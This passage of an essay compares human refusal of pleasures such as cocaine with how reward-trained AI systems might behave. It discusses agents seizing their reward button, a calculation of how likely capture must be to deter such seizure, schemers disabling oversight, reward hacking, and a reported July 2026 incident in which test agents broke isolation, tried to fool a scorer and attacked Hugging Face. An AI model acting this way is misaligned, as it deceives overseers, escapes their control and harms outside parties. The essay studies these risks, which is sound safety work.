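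There is a limit to how much a moment of distress can plausibly explain. Suppose the machine would add 5 units of reward a day for 40 years, or 73,000 in total. To outweigh that without discounting, ten minutes of disgust while deciding would have to be as bad as about 1,800 cocaine highs are good. Even for a very impatient person with a γ of 0.99 a day, the machine would be worth about 500 units, or more than 12 highs. Explaining a refusal this way therefore means assuming that the person feels extraordinary disgust, is extremely impatient or isn't really adding up the total. Herd's rough averaging avoids this problem only by giving up the claim that people add up rewards properly.

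To make the total-reward account testable, researchers would have to measure the disgust separately, before the person makes the choice. If disgust is a negative reward in the technical sense, it should discourage any behaviour that leads to it. An experimenter could give people a card game in which a blue card makes them vividly imagine taking the pill and a red card loses them £5. If they learn to avoid both cards equally quickly, the disgust is about as bad as losing £5. The experimenter would then have to measure the high on the same scale, using people who were willing to take it. If many people refused a high worth £500 when their disgust was only as bad as losing £5, and they expected no later harm, they were not maximising total reward.

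The method is imperfect because a thought can put people off through a stored value, without any new negative reward. This would make the disgust look larger than it is, which favours the total-reward account. If the account still clearly failed the test, that would be evidence against it. A brain scan alone wouldn't be enough, since dopamine responses follow surprise more closely than reward.

The learned-values account has the same fault if its defenders decide what a person values only after seeing what he chooses. They can then say that a man who takes the pill values pleasure and that a man who refuses it values sobriety. To avoid this, they need to find out what people value before predicting who will refuse.

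Weijers's slides contain a rough attempt. People who described their lives as flourishing were more likely to stay out of the machine, and people who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to go in. Both results fit learned values, but they also fit total reward, because unhappy people have less to lose. A third result fits learned values less well: among people who gave otherwise similar answers about their lives, those with more supportive relationships were less likely to stay out, although they had more to leave behind. Weijers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, so any of these patterns could be due to chance.

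A better experiment would offer the same people two machines that promised equal total reward, after counting all the distress, and vary only what they had to give up. A father might have to give up contact with his daughter for one machine and his old record collection for the other. If he had said beforehand that his daughter mattered far more to him, the learned-values account predicts that he is much more likely to refuse the first machine, while the total-reward account predicts no difference.

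## What the two accounts imply for AI systems trained on reward

The dispute about cocaine began as one about AI. Programmers train many AI systems by giving them a numerical reward, and some researchers fear that a powerful system would come to pursue the number itself and take control of whatever produces it. If people avoid cocaine only because it is a poor way to get total reward, that reason would not restrain an AI that had a better way. But an AI might refuse to take control of its reward if people refuse cocaine because of what they have learned to value.

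Turner is more optimistic about wireheading. In *Reward is not the optimization target* he concludes that it was never a likely problem for agents trained by reinforcement, unless someone can explain why thoughts about getting reward would come to dominate their decisions. A robot that wants rubbish in the bin can foresee that pressing its reward button would make it care about the button and stop tidying, so it leaves the button alone. Turner therefore advises researchers to stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise and to ask what kinds of thinking each reward strengthens.

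Training on varied tasks may be an exception. If programmers train an AI on both mazes and sonnets, its maze-solving habits get stronger only in mazes, while a habit of looking for reward could get stronger in every task. Turner replies that this training strengthens the habit of doing the tasks just as much. But Gwern's case of the switching levers showed that varied training can produce a reward tracker, and companies now train their models on a very wide mix of tasks.

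Unless designers take great care, Herd expects capable agents that plan ahead to pursue reward more strictly than people do, because they will predict it better. Yet he doubts that wireheading will decide whether a powerful AI harms people, because an AI would have to plan for a long time to build something that kept its reward coming, and its other wants, perhaps including concern for people, would influence that planning. This is not very reassuring, since an agent that strictly pursued reward would have few other wants. Herd has also said he isn't confident that his answer applies to the AIs that companies will build.

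Byrnes thinks an agent can refuse to wirehead and still be dangerous, because it wants whatever came just before its reward. An agent that wants people to press the red button doesn't want to wirehead, but it may well take the button from its owners. Even Turner's tidy robot might take the button, because, as his colleague Quintin Pope points out, it would probably want to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values.

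### The brakes an AI would lack

On the total-reward account, people avoid cocaine because of the harms that follow the high. Few of those harms would apply to an AI. A crash comes from human biology, but a program's reward is a number that falls after a high value only if a programmer writes a rule to make it fall. For an AI, then, a high would be like the harmless pill in the earlier example, and it could last beyond one evening, because an agent that controls its own reward can set it to the maximum every day.

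Reward doesn't damage a computer the way cocaine damages a heart. Losing friends or a job matters only to an agent that values them or gets reward from them. As for disapproval, Byrnes thinks people have a built-in reward for approval, and an AI would have one only if its training supplied it. Companies supply something similar when they reward a language model for answers that human raters like. But raters can approve only of what they see, and Byrnes expects such training to teach an agent to seem to have done the task and to avoid getting caught. One of his readers compares this to punishing students for cheating, which may teach them that cheating is wrong or may teach them to wait until the teacher leaves the room.

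The main remaining brake is that people can switch off or retrain an AI that they catch. Suppose that an agent earns an average of 0.6 units of reward a day by honest work. It could instead spend ten days, without reward, trying to seize its reward button. If it succeeds it gets 1 unit a day from then on, and if people catch it, it gets nothing. Seizing the button brings more total reward when

γ¹⁰ × (1 − q) > 0.6

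where q is the chance that people catch it. The table shows how large that chance must be to deter the agent.

| Discount factor per day (γ) | Chance of getting caught needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 34% |
| 0.96 | 10% |
| 0.95 | none |

Patience leads a person to avoid cocaine, because the harms come later, but it gives an AI more reason to seize its reward button, because the benefits come later. A very clever AI might also be able to reduce its chance of getting caught.

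### Addicts as a model of dangerous AI

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner think drug addicts are a real-life example of what AI researchers fear. Nadia Mir-Montazeri, a doctor who has worked on a psychiatric ward, describes "Dave", a composite of several patients. He repeatedly comes home in tears, promises his family he has changed, stays for a few nights and leaves with their valuables. Dave needs help from people who would refuse it if they knew what he wanted, so he has an incentive to deceive them. An AI whose goals differed from its operators' would have the same incentive.

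The philosopher Nick Bostrom has listed five aims that would help an agent with almost any goal. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner find three of them in addicts, including gathering resources and keeping their goals unchanged. But addicts don't try to make themselves more intelligent, and their thinking tends to get worse as the addiction progresses. This makes them easier to see through and limits the harm they can do. An AI has no such limit by default. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner mention the idea of creating one by giving an AI less computing power as its accumulated reward grows.

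The difference may be even larger. A reader of Byrnes argues that if programmers design a reward well, an AI would become more capable by pursuing more of it. That seems right for reward earned by doing difficult tasks, but it is less clear for an agent that holds down a reward button, because it would practise nothing else.

Addicts are less single-minded than the comparison suggests. Many respond to small vouchers, and most eventually stop, so other rewards and values evidently still influence them. Addicts have also already tried the drug, so their behavior can show how an agent might act once it wants one thing very strongly, but not how likely an AI is to develop such a strong desire.

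### Removing the competing drives on purpose

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes describes how programmers could deliberately create an AI addicted to a reward button. They first let the AI learn about the world. Then they connect its reward to a physical button and press it a few times, with the AI seeing each press on video just before the reward arrives. They also turn off its other rewards, such as one for satisfying curiosity, and reset its value function to zero. After that, they can offer to press the button in return for work.

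For example, they might give the AI $100,000 and promise to press the button if it turns this into $1 billion, but only after a year of checks for lawbreaking. Byrnes thinks such offers would get a lot of useful work out of the AI until it became able to seize the button or manipulate the people who press it. He calls the plan terrible, but analyses it because he expects people to be tempted by it.

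One reader objected that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, so an AI might try to remove its own craving. Byrnes replied that addicts feel this way because they have many other drives, which the programmers in his example have removed from the AI. He compared the result to depression, in which favourite music and the company of friends lose their appeal. Neither explanation of why people refuse cocaine would then give the AI a reason to avoid the button, because it has no other rewards to lose by pursuing the button and no other values that the button could threaten.

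This is compatible with Turner's view. According to Byrnes, Turner denies that every AI will end up wanting someone to press the button, while Byrnes claims only that programmers can produce such an AI if they try. Byrnes is much less sure what it would do with real power. It might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or make more buttons, but he expects it to want most people out of the way.

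### One behaviour, several motives

These arguments predict what different kinds of AI would do, so it matters which kind training actually produces. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) approaches this by asking which patterns of thinking cause training to keep them. Its author explains the idea further in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, which describes three main possibilities:

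- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something close to it, such as influence over what the AI does after training.
- A *schemer* has some other long-term goal, and does well in training so that it can gain power later.
- A *kludge* wants a collection of things that went along with success in training, such as passing tests or pleasing the user.

Suppose programmers reward an AI for writing programs that pass a set of tests, and cheating on the tests is easy. A schemer, a fitness-seeker and a kludge will all cheat, so the programmers can't tell them apart by watching them train. After training, the schemer may try to disable oversight. A capable fitness-seeker may find new ways to control its score. The kludge is less likely to pursue a completely unfamiliar strategy well, because it is motivated only by things that worked in training.

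Refusing cocaine raises the same difficulty. The kludge resembles a learned value as Turner describes it, and the fitness-seeker resembles a reward optimiser. The author admits that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on what AIs want. The model also leaves out culture, which explains much of what people want and may later affect AIs that communicate and remember more.

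### What trained models have shown so far

Researchers have often observed AI models cheating on tasks, which they call *reward hacking*. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) argues that the term covers two things. In one, training strengthens bad behaviour because the reward function gives it a high score. For example, a model may learn to flatter people because raters prefer flattery, without cheating on any task. In the other, a model cheats on a task someone has set it. This may happen when no reward is involved, as when a finished model cheats on a customer's test.

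*Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports early signs of motivations that resemble reward-seeking. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, objects to treating OpenAI's experiments on cheating models as evidence of reward-seeking. He thinks the models were trying to do things such as pass the tests, and he notes that the examples he discusses don't mention reward. He also rejects a comparison with people who cheat for money, because those people already wanted money, while an AI doesn't start out wanting reward.

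The missing mentions of reward are weak evidence against a reward motive, since a model could pursue reward without writing about it. Cheating isn't strong evidence for a reward motive either. If programs that passed their tests always earned reward, a model could have come to want the tests to pass, and cheating can make them pass. Turner once drafted an admission that his essay had been partly wrong about reward hacking. He changed his mind because the essay had never been about exploiting badly specified tasks, and he blames the word "reward" for the confusion.

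An experimenter could separate the two motives by telling a model that today's scorer is faulty and gives full marks only to programs that fail the tests. A model motivated by passing the tests should write a working program, while one motivated by the score should write a broken one. The result would still need careful interpretation, because the model might not believe the description, or might write a working program only because it thinks the user wants one.

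Some people doubt that the difference matters much. One commenter argues that it appears only when an AI can overwrite the reward number in a computer's memory, and that a model in ordinary use has no such number. Another replies that future AIs may keep learning from reward while they work. If so, developers who expect a true reward optimiser should work harder to protect the reward itself.

### The July 2026 incident

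In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their investigation for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

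Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and the agents assigned to them looked for another way to pass. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the required answers. But they expected the scorer to check how they had found those answers too, so they tried to learn more about the scorer and to disguise what they had done. Wijk and colleagues judge that the attack grew out of this effort, and that the agents seemed to be trying to understand the scorer more than to steal solutions. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never turned on the check the agents were trying to fool.

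The agents went to great lengths to pass the evaluation, but that doesn't show that they valued reward. An evaluation score normally isn't used to train the model, so it isn't a reward in the technical sense. The agents may have wanted to pass because passing had accompanied reward in training, or because they treated the score as a stand-in for reward.

Some agents also risked failing their own exercises so that others could learn. Agents that recruited volunteers looked for those with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. An agent that cared only about its own score might have agreed, but it would have had no reason to. Volunteers may have counted other agents' scores as their own. Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help "peers", which seems more like a learned value.

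The investigation can't settle the matter because how the behaviour arose in training was outside its scope, and the investigators couldn't run experiments on the main model involved. They had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse over a thousand very long records.

### Brakes that designers could add

If an AI does want a high score, its developers could give it one. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests satisfying such wants when this is safe and takes few resources, as long as nobody has caught the AI behaving dangerously. This would leave the AI more or less sated. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* explains why this approach might work better on fitness-seekers than on schemers. Many fitness-seekers would be satisfied with modest resources, and separate copies usually don't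 share a goal, whereas a classic schemer wants control of all the world's resources.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes training an AI to care about a score. When people start using the AI, the developer sets the score permanently to its maximum, so cheating can't raise it. Honest work can't raise it either, so the AI needs some other motive for working.

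Bostrom suggested a different way to restrain an AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Byrnes quotes. The AI would receive secret codes that it valued, one after another. The first would give it 99% of all the value it could ever get, the second 99% of what remained, and so on. If it cooperates, it has at least a 99% chance of receiving the next code, so it expects at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the maximum. If rebelling carries a 2% risk of losing everything, it can expect no more than 0.98 from rebelling, so cooperating is slightly better. The scheme works by making the AI extremely impatient, like the agent in the last row of the earlier table.

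Bostrom also saw that the idea could fail if the AI decided that seizing the codes was safer than relying on its operators, who might break their promise or die. Byrnes considers the idea only slightly better than a button on a wall.

A commenter called hillz wants developers to make AIs more averse to risk and less willing to break rules as they become more capable. Bostrom's example shows that caution could backfire if the AI thinks relying on people is the greater risk. But hillz's main point is that a society can survive with a small percentage of drug addicts, whereas not even one powerful AI can be allowed to disempower humanity in order to wirehead. If each of 1,000 powerful AIs independently had a one in 1,000 chance of trying to do this, the chance that at least one would try would be about 63%.

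AIs may not act independently, either. People differ in their genes, upbringing and friends, so a drug that tempts one person may not tempt another. Copies of a model share the same training, so they may all give in to the same temptation. In the July incident, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the main message board joined the attack once it was under way.
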